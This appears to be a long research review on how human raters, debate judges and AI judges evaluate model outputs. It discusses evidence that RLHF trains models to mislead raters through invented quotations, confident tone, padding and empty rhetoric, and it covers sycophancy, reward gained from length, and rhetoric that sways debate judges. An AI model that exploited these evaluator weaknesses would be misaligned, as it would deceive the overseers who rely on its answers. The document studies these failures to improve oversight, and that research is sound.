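The result dates from 2024 and concerns two models with about seven billion parameters each, which are much weaker than current ones. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models never received the passage, so they could not score answers for correctness. Because of these two faults, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly.

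Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had lost some text, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the study with human raters.

This flaw seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, at least for question answering. But the raters did accept 70 per cent of the wrong answers in the comparison, even with the full passage in front of them. The flaw is even slightly useful for studying judges, because training made the answers more convincing while leaving their correctness almost unchanged.

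### Reading the result through the theories

Under both theories, the bonus should have raised the raters' motivation, while the time limit and the difficult material restricted their ability. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, so a rater would have had to read over 1,200 words a minute to finish one. Most raters presumably had to search the passage for support, and a plausible quotation from the model seems to save them that search.

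However, Wen and colleagues did not vary the bonus, the time limit or the difficulty within a task, so the experiment cannot show whether raters would have done worse without a bonus or caught the errors with an hour. It also cannot show that the bonus motivated anyone. Before the model's training, raters on the general-reward questions were right 59.2 per cent of the time, which earns an average of about $2.39 per question. Three minutes of work therefore earned them about 14 cents more than the $2.25 they would have averaged by guessing.

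The programming bonus was larger but oddly designed, because claiming full confidence always has the highest expected pay. A rater who is 60 per cent sure of a verdict can expect $5.80 for claiming full confidence, $3.20 for claiming 75 per cent and $2 for choosing "unsure". The researchers partly intended this, because they wanted to discourage "unsure". Yet raters who were fooled by the trained model's wrong programs mostly claimed 75 per cent, so they were evidently not just trying to maximize their pay.

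It is also unclear whether peripheral cues decided these verdicts. The trained model invented statistics and quotations that raters found convincing. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through its argument. A rater who weighs an invented quotation and finds it relevant is using the central route, even though the evidence is false.

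This is even clearer for programming. The trained model's programs were tangled and hard to read, so raters relied more on tests. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the rater's first test. These raters were examining the content, but their tests were too easy.

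Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking one wrong answer, varying its tone and its invented quotations independently, and giving some raters three minutes and others half an hour. If raters are relying on tone, a confident version without quotations should do well under the short limit. If the quotations persuade them, the answer should lose much of its approval without the quotations, whatever its tone.

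### Assertive answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested style more directly. They told several models to answer cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. Paid workers recruited through Prolific then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

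| Instruction to the model | Marked wrong by workers | Marked wrong by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers missed most of the errors in every style except the cautious one. They marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found about twice as many there as in the cautious answers (24.6 against 12.5 per cent). Each of the researchers' figures covers only about 60 answers, so that difference could be due to chance. But the workers' figures differ in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain unless the tone affected the workers' judgement.

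Complex language had little effect on the workers' ratings, as in the earlier test of the "guru effect". Unlike the jurors in the PCB trial, these workers saw no credentials they could rely on.

Besides differing in tone, cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims, and the models refused far more requests when told to be cautious (24 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent). The researchers who did the checking also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledged that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

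Workers' overall impression of an answer may also have affected their factual checks. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge the facts separately. This resembles the bias hypothesis, except that the impression came from the content rather than from a cue.

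The pay gave workers a reason to hurry. They received 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. That implies a median of less than 2 minutes and 50 seconds per pair, including any time spent looking up facts on Google or Wikipedia, as they were supposed to do. Apart from attention checks, the payment as described did not depend on accuracy.

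### How closely do raters read?

More recent studies report a wide range of judging times. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took a median of about 48 seconds to judge how helpful or harmless a response was. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long responses to a deliberately hard query took 419 seconds. The tasks explain much of that gap, but people also differ on the same task. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gave seven people the same 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Each pair had about 900 words, so reading one in 108 seconds would require 500 words a minute and leave no time for the six ratings.

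*ResponseRank* (2025) treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. It compares each rater's response times only with that rater's own times on texts of similar length. Without these adjustments, the method might treat a careless rater's quick clicks as strong preferences.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if their choice was switched. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI responses. On four trials each, Wu labelled the response they had rejected as their choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the switches. One participant praised a factually wrong answer as "specific and accurate" after choosing the other one.

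This suggests that many raters remembered only vaguely what they had read, and it means that a sensible written reason is poor evidence of how a rater reached a verdict. The raters may still have chosen carefully, since memory for the arguments hardly predicted attitudes in the exam experiment.

Adding more raters might not solve the problem. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. The inconsistency was mostly in one direction, so averaging over more people of the same kind would not cancel it out.

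### When paying for accuracy works

Bonuses are common in research on people who make decisions with AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers and found that 88 discussed payment, and 47 of those mentioned both base pay and a bonus. But bonuses may not improve judgment. In *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for doing well. The most common result was no change in average performance.

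Pay helped mainly when trying harder led to better results. In one study of auditing, people paid for each correct item recalled 12.0 of 28 items, compared with 9.8 for people paid a flat fee. But paying per correct item hardly improved their ability to recognize items on a list (16.3, compared with 15.8), where extra effort is less useful. Introducing a small reward made a difference more often than increasing an existing one.

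Pay sometimes made people less accurate. In another study, participants predicted which students had won honours, using a formula that the researchers told them was right 70 per cent of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66 per cent right. Those paid for correct predictions tended to trust their own judgment instead and got 63 per cent right. A motivated judge may therefore abandon a simple rule that works.

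Camerer and Hogarth explain the pattern with what they call cognitive capital, the knowledge and skills a person brings to the task. Effort improves performance only if that capital suits the task. This closely matches the claim in both persuasion theories that motivation has little effect without ability.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, varied the bonus, which Wen and colleagues had not done. People on Prolific judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and could research them online. Some could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent right on six or more sentences. On sentences that were difficult for an AI fact-checker, the bonus made people slower, but their accuracy rose only from 67.3 to 68.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

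Some participants also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. Without a bonus, they did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, and the bonus did not fix this. If the AI's verdict served as a source cue, this is more evidence against the idea that motivation weakens a cue's influence. The one encouraging result was that unaided raters did better on those same sentences with a bonus (67.1 per cent, compared with 61.4), but this only just reached significance (p = .049) and was one of several comparisons.

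The bonus may have seemed out of reach. A rater who is right 67 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of reaching the target on 14 sentences, about an hour's work. The chance is 36 per cent on only six sentences, so the scheme favoured raters who did few sentences.

Helping raters check the content improved their accuracy more than paying them a bonus did. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the search results and quotations that the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent without any bonus (p = .023). In a later round, the evidence no longer helped. Unaided raters from the same pool reached 74.1 per cent, probably because they had practised.

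### When having to justify a verdict works

A developer could also make raters answer for their verdicts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied accountability for decades, told Government Executive (2017) that only quite specific forms of it make people think more self-critically. They must expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said. Knowing this before they see the evidence also matters. In a 1983 experiment on a legal case, people in this position remembered more of the evidence and did not give too much weight to whatever came first.

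People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, describe this as the low-effort option for people who have not yet committed to a view. *Do the Right Thing* reports similar behavior outside the laboratory, in a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff. Accountability sometimes led people to emphasize information that was acceptable to those they answered to, even when it was not the most accurate.

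Even the right kind of accountability can make judgments worse. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked students to predict the grades of a student named Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis, made their predictions less extreme. The effect was stronger among students who had to justify their predictions. These students also made more use of additional relevant facts, so accountability made them use more information without making them better at choosing it.

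A rater who has to justify a verdict on a long answer may find the error in paragraph six, but may also give credit for five paragraphs of padding. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, and a later National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis cites their review in concluding that accountability "is no panacea".

A common way to hold raters accountable is to ask them to explain each choice in writing afterwards. By then they have a verdict to defend, and Wu's raters defended even verdicts they had never given. Asking raters to mark good and bad passages as they read might work better. In the study of text spans, the full marking procedure took only 9 per cent longer than a plain comparison, but the study did not test whether marking made the comparisons more accurate.

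### Predictions for four ways of managing raters

Researchers could test the following predictions by randomly assigning raters to conditions and giving them all the same pairs of answers. Each pair should have a known correct answer, and a coin toss should decide which answer gets the extra polish.

Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison (piece-rate pay) should work faster than raters paid by the hour, and argument quality should affect their verdicts less. Polish should also affect their verdicts more, though the experiments on deadlines give weaker support for this. The prediction fails if piece-rate raters take half as long but choose the correct answer just as often, including when the wrong answer is the polished one. If they don't work faster, the experiment has not tested the prediction.

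An accuracy bonus should help with pairs that similar raters can settle when they have plenty of time and the right tools, and do little for other pairs. If raters with a bonus spent longer on the pairs they could settle but got no more of them right, that would count against this prediction. Jain and colleagues found something close to this, but they did not establish which sentences their raters could settle.

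The effect of an audit should depend on whom the raters have to satisfy. Raters who know beforehand that an expert will check a random sample of their verdicts against the facts should rely less on polish. If the audit instead compares them with other raters, they should rely on it more. Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose the polished answer in a pair. A rater who knows that answer is wrong still has a 70 per cent chance of matching a randomly chosen colleague by picking it. The prediction is wrong if polish has the same effect under both kinds of audit.

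If raters in the question-answering task had 30 minutes instead of three, they should approve fewer wrong answers with invented quotations, because they could check the quotations against the passage. People without a time limit established the correct answers, so the passages contain what a rater needs. If raters use the extra time and still approve these answers as often, lack of time was not the problem. If they stop after four minutes, they were satisfied too early, and a longer limit will not help. Extra time should help less on the programming task unless raters also write harder tests.

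### Why training makes cues less informative

Relying on cues is often sensible for a rater, at least at first. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 80 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones sound confident. A rater who approves every confident answer and rejects the rest will be right 75 per cent of the time without checking anything.

Suppose a developer trains the model on this rater's verdicts, and it learns to sound more confident. Most of the change happens in wrong answers, because 70 per cent of them did not already sound confident, compared with 20 per cent of correct ones. If the model comes to sound confident in 95 per cent of both, the same rule is right only half the time. Approval has risen from 55 to 95 per cent and the false-positive rate from 30 to 95 per cent, but the share of correct answers has not changed. Wen and colleagues found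 a milder version of this pattern.

In this example, the cue has lost its validity, meaning its value as a sign of a correct answer, because the model now produces it whether the answer is right or wrong. The rater is no lazier or less able than before. A rater who never learns which verdicts were wrong has no reason to stop trusting the cue.

Length is a likely peripheral cue. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which tested how well people recognize better legal work, the better answers were usually longer, and about 66 per cent of the raters' advantage over guessing was associated with length. That may not be a bias, since careful legal work often needs more words. But a model trained on such verdicts can earn reward by writing longer answers that are no more careful. Reward models may also rely on length when the verdicts contain little information about quality. As Wu randomly reversed more of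 the verdicts in a training set, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good. This only suggests that the training made it more assertive, because the models differed in other ways too. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared the same model before and after such training. Afterwards, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but on a test set about shopping advice the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data can lead a model to agree with its users too much.

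The loss of validity can be avoided. When Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the passage, being right became a better way to earn reward, and accuracy rose. A cue is most likely to lose its validity when a model can add it easily and nobody checks the content behind it.

Genuine checks can lose their validity in the same way. Before training, passing a rater's first simple test was fairly good evidence that a program worked, because wrong programs typically failed it. After the model was rewarded for passing simple tests, its wrong programs could pass three to five of the raters' tests. To keep such checks informative, a developer has to hold some of them out of training and make them hard to predict.

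## Human judges of AI debates: the detective-story experiment

The raters who accepted invented quotations had no one to tell them which quotations to check. In AI debate, an opponent can do this. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that debate's success depends on its human judges, and called for experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge. They suspected that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust could improve once an opponent exposes the bias, while a judge who likes having a prejudice confirmed could become more prejudiced.

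In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate for the wrong side. They built 68 debates from four detective stories with known culprits, including one about a diamond necklace that disappears during a cocktail party. One AI speaker accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an opening account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and neither was allowed to invent facts. In 64 of the debates, the researchers changed one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways. They changed the true and the false accusation equally often, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

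The 369 participants, recruited through Prolific, each judged one debate without seeing the story behind it. There was no deadline, and a correct verdict added 50 cents to a payment of $4.50. Participants had to open the speeches in order and wait for a countdown before moving on. The countdowns took between 61 and 83 seconds in total. The researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. These rules made it hard to skip the text, but a judge can wait for a countdown without thinking, and the researchers did not measure elaboration.

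### Two changes of style and two of argument

Overall, the four changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (p = .002), but none had a significant effect by itself.

| Change | What the researchers altered | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second reason, with facts and an explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Jargon | Put the same content into legal, forensic or technical wording | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
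| Fallacies | Drew faulty inferences from the same facts | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Anchoring | Made one interpretation the starting point and returned to it in the rebuttal | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| All four | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The theories would class jargon as a style cue, because it leaves the facts and reasons unchanged. Length is usually a style cue too, but here the longer speeches also contained a second reason. A judge who prefers the longer speech may be responding to its length or may find the second reason convincing. Chaiken's comparison of six arguments with two had the same problem.

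Fallacies change the argument itself. The researchers used seven, including the straw man, which attacks a distorted version of the opponent's claim, and the false dilemma, which leaves out plausible alternatives. A judge who examines the reasoning should hold these against the speaker. The estimated effect instead favors the speaker, although its interval includes a small penalty. The Nijmegen students who read about oral exams also rarely noticed flawed reasoning. Anchoring changes the framing. It is the closest of the four to the bias hypothesis because an early interpretation may affect how judges understand later evidence.

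The two style changes average about 9 points and the two argument changes about 8. The standard error of the difference is roughly 6 points, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about which type matters more.

### How much does a shift of 8.6 points mean?

Judges chose the first speaker's side 66.9 per cent of the time when that side used the rhetoric, and 49.7 per cent of the time when the other side did. The reported shift is half of this difference. But when neither side used the rhetoric, judges chose the first speaker's side 70.8 per cent of the time, so in the raw figures it helped only the second speaker. This may be due to chance, since only 72 people judged an unchanged debate. Speaking order may explain the first speaker's lead, but the researchers kept the order fixed within each story, so differences between the stories could also explain it.

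The arguments seem not to have settled who was guilty. The innocent suspect in each debate was the one whom readers of the original story had suspected most, and people who judged unchanged debates were right only about 51 per cent of the time. The debates were similar in this way to the ambiguous description of the XT-100, which motivated readers interpreted in line with its source. But 50 cents is a small incentive, and judges who were hardly thinking would also follow cues. Liu and colleagues did not vary the incentive or the clarity of the evidence, so their result is consistent with the bias hypothesis but does not test it.

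Any cue has its largest effect in percentage points when a question is evenly balanced. The estimated effect of the rhetoric is 0.37 in log-odds, which raises a 50 per cent chance of winning to 59 per cent. If the arguments alone gave the correct side an 89 per cent chance, the same effect would raise it to 92 per cent if that side used the rhetoric, or lower it to 85 per cent if the other side did.

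Across all the debates, judges were right 51.5 per cent of the time, so accusing the real culprit gave debaters an advantage of 1.5 points over chance. Using the rhetoric gave them an advantage of 8.6 points. The difference suggests cue dominance but does not establish it, because two of the four changes affected the arguments as well as the style, and the debater making the true accusation does not always have the better argument. Four stories are also too few to show how much accusing the real culprit usually helps.

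The researchers also selected rhetoric that was likely to work. They showed each changed debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the rhetoric and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The selection does not invalidate the test on people, because it did not use human verdicts. It does mean ordinary jargon or padding may have an effect smaller than 8.6 points. A model trained to win debates would go through a similar selection, though, and might find rhetoric that works better.

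A bigger limitation is that the opponent never responded to the rhetoric. The researchers changed one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were, so the opponent could not point out a straw man or translate the jargon into plain English. This made the comparison cleaner but removed much of the protection that debate is supposed to offer. The experiment also had no group that read only one side, so it cannot show whether having an opponent reduced the rhetoric's effect. It shows that a debate does not automatically cancel out one side's rhetoric, a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

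### Judges who noticed the rhetoric

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about biased debating, which the researchers defined as features of style or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of the 297 people who judged a changed debate, 88 (30 per cent) correctly identified the side that used the rhetoric. Those 88 chose that side 48 per cent of the time, while the others chose it 63 per cent of the time (p = .014).

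Noticing the rhetoric may have helped judges resist it. But judges who had just rejected a side had a reason to call it biased, so their verdicts could have influenced their reports of bias. Judges also reported bias in 49 per cent of the unchanged debates, compared with 55 per cent of the changed ones, so some of the correct reports were probably lucky. To test whether noticing the rhetoric protects judges, researchers would have to warn a random half of them before they read the debates.

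Even if identifying the rhetoric does protect judges from it, it may not make them more accurate. Those who identified the side with the rhetoric were right 52 per cent of the time, and the others 51 per cent. In this experiment, the rhetoric supported the truth as often as the falsehood, so a judge who distrusts every speaker who uses jargon will reject some correct accusations. Familiarity with the type of rhetoric made no difference to how often people followed it.

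Another finding seems to favour judges who concentrate on content. Of the 242 people whose explanations the researchers coded, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, and the rest 46 per cent. However, 53 of the 56 people who relied on physical evidence had judged one of the two easiest stories. In one, about a missing quarterback, they did worse than the others (63 per cent compared with 76). Their overall advantage comes mainly from the necklace story, where they were right 85 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. In that story, the thief had left marks in the carpet with her high heels, so the physical evidence happened to point to her.

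Judges also chose for themselves what to concentrate on, and they explained their verdicts only afterwards. Telling randomly chosen judges to look for physical evidence, across many stories, would show whether doing so helps. It might do harm where such evidence is misleading. Even the judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the speaker who used the rhetoric in 31 of 45 cases.

### A study in which debate helped

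In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured what people believed before and after a debate. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. In one case, they decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or supported research into them and then lost interest. They rated their confidence, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

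In this group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028). Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four did the reverse. The group started below chance because the researchers had written each false statement to fit a broader false belief, such as that no one has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants held the relevant belief, and they accounted for 11 of the 15 net corrections. With only 92 people, the final 57.6 per cent is not reliably better than guessing.

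Another 80 people could question a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, a setup researchers call consultancy. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. In the debate group, average confidence rose from 58 to 68.

The paper does not directly test whether people gained more from debate than from one-sided advice. Its published counts imply that the changes in accuracy differed by about 19 points, or a little more than two standard errors. The final accuracies differed by only 9 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and it also earned more per hour.

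One-sided advice was also at a disadvantage because the researchers assigned each adviser a statement to defend, and it was false about half of the time. A judge who always followed the adviser would therefore have been right about half of the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that one-sided advice can look artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it would not endorse. An adviser free to choose would probably have said that supersonic airliners existed. The study is therefore better evidence that an opponent limits the damage from misleading advice than evidence that debate beats the advice an AI model would normally give.

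Debate helped these judges, whereas the detective judges did little better than guess. One possible reason is that the debates these judges read had more informative content. A debater who defended the ban on supersonic flights could mention that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976, and the opponent had to argue around it. In the detective debates, both speakers had true facts and a plausible story. Confidence was also a better guide to accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues. Of the people who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, including some who later discussed it with others, 61 per cent were right, as were 74 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 75. The most confident detective judges were right less than half the time. The studies used different tasks, so these comparisons only suggest that judges follow the content when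 it favours one side.

Discussing the debate in groups after reading it did not make judges more accurate. Their accuracy was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. This gives little support to the hope that mock jurors would notice their reliance on credentials during deliberation, although these judges had no credentials to discuss.

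### Does the sufficiency threshold explain who gained?

Carro and colleagues report that people with low initial confidence benefited more from debate. The heuristic-systematic model offers an explanation. If two people want to be equally sure, the one who starts less confident has a larger gap to close and so should examine the arguments more closely.

The evidence for this effect is weak, and the effect may not exist. People with low confidence gained only 3.8 to 4.6 points more than the others, depending on the cutoff for low confidence, and none of the comparisons was significant (all p > .15).

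If it does exist, the threshold is only one possible cause. The gap that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe also depends on how sure a person wants to be, which the study did not measure. Someone at 40 who wants to reach 50 has a smaller gap than someone at 70 who wants to reach 90. A person unsure about mirror molecules may not care about them.

People with low confidence could also change their minds more easily without thinking any harder. Suppose two judges take the same amount from a debate, which doubles each one's odds that the true statement is correct. A judge who was 55 per cent sure of the false statement now gives the true one a 62 per cent chance and switches, while a judge who was 80 per cent sure gives it a 33 per cent chance and does not.

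An experiment could separate these explanations by lowering the confidence of a random half of the judges, for instance by telling them truthfully that most people get questions on the topic wrong. The researchers would ask all the judges how sure they wanted to be, record how long they read, and give some of them a debate with weaker arguments for the true side. If the threshold is responsible, the less confident judges should read for longer and respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. If they switch more often without doing either, they started with weaker opinions.

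The results for one-sided advice fit the threshold account slightly better. Confidence rose by 16 points without any gain in accuracy, as expected if a fluent, unopposed case satisfies people before they have examined it. But participants rated their confidence only before and after the whole session, so the ratings cannot show when anyone stopped thinking.

### How an opponent could make checking cheaper

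To find an error in a long answer, a judge has to suspect one exists, locate it and check it. An opponent can do the first two. Suppose answer B in the dosing example makes 20 claims, one of which is wrong, and each takes a minute to check. A judge who has three minutes and picks claims at random has a 15 per cent chance of finding the error. If an opponent names the wrong claim, the judge can confirm the error in one minute. If a dishonest opponent attacks a correct claim, the judge can dismiss the attack just as quickly.

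This would help judges through their ability, not their motivation. Irving and Askell wrote that honest debaters could help someone who can check facts but does not know where to look. The advantage disappears if the opponent can make 20 accusations, or if each one takes an hour to check. Judges also need something to check the claims against. The detective judges never saw the stories, and Carro and colleagues told their participants not to look anything up, so neither experiment tested this mechanism properly.

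Debate could also improve verdicts by making judges think more. An opponent may do this by creating a conflict, as the clash between cue and content did in Maheswaran and Chaiken's experiment. But not every surprise has this effect, since according to Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), people tend to think less about a message when its source takes an unexpected position.

An opponent may also provide information that the judge would not otherwise get. Elasky and colleagues note that debate can beat one-sided advice when the debaters have read a passage that the judge has not, because they reveal evidence from it. Debate had a smaller advantage in other research, which used weaker AI models to judge tasks such as mathematics and coding.

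Finally, two equally fluent debaters cancel out the effect of each other's style. With the numbers in the earlier table, a low-elaboration judge whose polished adviser was wrong half the time would be right about 55 per cent of the time (the average of 95 and 14), but 65 per cent of the time when both sides are equally polished. Debate could therefore raise accuracy by about 10 percentage points without making the judge think harder. In the detective debates, only one side had the rhetoric, which would partly undo this benefit.

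Researchers could separate the four explanations by giving every judge a long, polished case for one answer, along with access to the sources behind it, and then making one change at random.

| Change to the one-sided case | Explanation that predicts higher accuracy |
|---|---|
| A marker on one claim to check | Checking becomes cheaper |
| One sentence of disagreement, with no reason | Conflict makes judges think more |
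| A separate case for the other answer that does not mention the first | Judges gain missing information |
| The same case in plain wording | The style cue disappears |

Half of the original cases would have to argue for the correct answer. In those cases, the marker should be on a true claim that a dishonest opponent might attack. Otherwise, judges could do well by distrusting anything with a marker or an objection.

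If the marker works by making checking easier, it should raise accuracy without adding to the time judges spend, and it should help more with 20 claims than with three. It should barely help judges without access to the sources. If conflict is responsible, the bare sentence of disagreement should make judges spend longer and improve their accuracy. More than one explanation could be true, and the sizes of the gains would show which matters most.

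Researchers could also repeat the detective experiment and let the opponent respond to the rhetoric in half of the debates. If pointing out a straw man removes its advantage, the original design understated what debate can do. The new experiment would need many more judges. The original had about 75 for each type of rhetoric, which gave a standard error of around 5.5 points, and reducing that to 1.5 points would take about 1,000 per type.

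## Fast AI judges: typed decision models against models that write reasons

Researchers can put thousands of cases to an AI judge for a few dollars, far less than an experiment with a thousand human judges would cost. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent about 15,000 requests to each of 15 AI judges to see which cues changed their verdicts. Eight were typed decision models, which take a text and a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each answer in one pass, without writing any text. The other seven were LLM judges that wrote a short explanation before giving a verdict. If judges who think less rely more on cues, the typed models should rely on them more than the LLM judges do.

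### What could stand in for motivation, ability and time?

Ability is the easiest of these to carry over to a model, because a developer can choose a more capable model, give it tools or supply a reference answer. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 typed decision models on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs that differ in correctness. The models chose the right answer in 66.6 to 84.6 per cent of pairs. Eleven of the 14 reached at least 90 per cent when given a short reference answer that GPT-5.6 had written for each question. The reference answer makes the content easier to check, much as a worked calculation does for a rater.

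The usual stand-in for time is the computation a model uses for each verdict, especially the reasoning it writes first. But a hurried person skips text, while a typed model processes every word of both answers in about a second. It is more like the distracted students who heard a whole speech than the students who had 20 seconds for a page. Model size also complicates the comparison, because a 27-billion-parameter model can do more arithmetic in one pass over a long prompt than a 4-billion-parameter model does in reading the prompt and writing some reasoning. In that single pass, however, the larger model cannot write down an intermediate result and build on it.

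A model may not reason much longer when it is allowed to. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) raised Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), but its average use rose only from 437 to 620. Kraishan did not test whether the model stops because it has reached some level of confidence, as the sufficiency threshold would imply.

The comparison is weakest for motivation. A developer can instruct a judge to be careful, but a typed model makes one pass regardless. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants, but answer order still biased all eight typed models. A developer can also reward a model for correct verdicts during training, but this happens long before the model sees the question, so it is more like education than a stake in the outcome.

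### Counting the verdicts that a cue changed

Lukassen and colleagues took nine of their twelve tests from CALM, a benchmark of biases in LLM judges, and added three. Each test starts with pairs of answers in which one is supposed to be better, then makes one change. One test adds an invented citation to an answer, and another adds a sentence claiming that 90 per cent of people prefer the worse answer. The verdict should change in only one of the twelve tests, which breaks the better answer's reasoning.

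An AI judge may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore sent each original prompt twice, subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced, and called the remainder the excess. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when it receives the same prompts again, and 26 when someone adds a citation. The excess is 26 − 10 = 16 verdicts per 100.

This correction slightly understates the citation's effect. If the citation alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts, chance reverses 2 of those and changes 8 of the other 80, so the researchers see 18 + 8 = 26 changes. The correction still matters because most typed models are much more consistent than LLM judges. Without it, the median typed model would look more robust than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of the eleven tests instead of three.

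A judge counted as biased in a test if the 95 per cent interval for its excess lay entirely above 5 verdicts per 100. The typed models were biased in three to eight of the twelve tests, and the five LLM judges released in 2026 were biased in three to five. Among the LLM judges from CALM's original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo was biased in seven tests and GPT-4o in four. The table shows the tests in which at least three judges of either kind were biased.

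| Change to the prompt | Typed models biased (of 8) | 2026 LLM judges biased (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone in one answer | 8 | 5 |
| Answers in the opposite order | 8 | 0 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 5 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 7 | 3 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| Well-known model named as author of the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
| Padding in the better answer | 3 | 5 |

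Order, claimed majorities and famous names affected the typed models more than the LLM judges. The last two are source cues, and the theories predict that a judge who thinks less will rely on them more. But padding in the better answer biased all five LLM judges and only three typed models. It lowered the median LLM judge's accuracy from 97 to 85 per cent and the median typed model's from 99 to 94. The two kinds of judge were close when averaged over all the tests, with an excess of 11.5 verdicts per 100 for the median typed model and 9.7 for the median 2026 LLM judge.

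The median LLM judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much as the median typed model and took six times as long, for that small difference in average bias. Six of the eight typed models also repeated more than 99.7 per cent of their verdicts on a set of varied user questions, compared with 91 to 98 per cent for the LLM judges.

### Why accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent

Tone had the largest effect. For CALM, GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten answers to be cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their conclusions. When the better answer had one of these tones, the median typed model's accuracy fell from 99 to 42 per cent. When the worse answer did, accuracy hardly changed. Emotional tone therefore made the models less likely to choose an answer.

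Writing an explanation first did not protect the LLM judges. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell even further, from 97 to 30 per cent.

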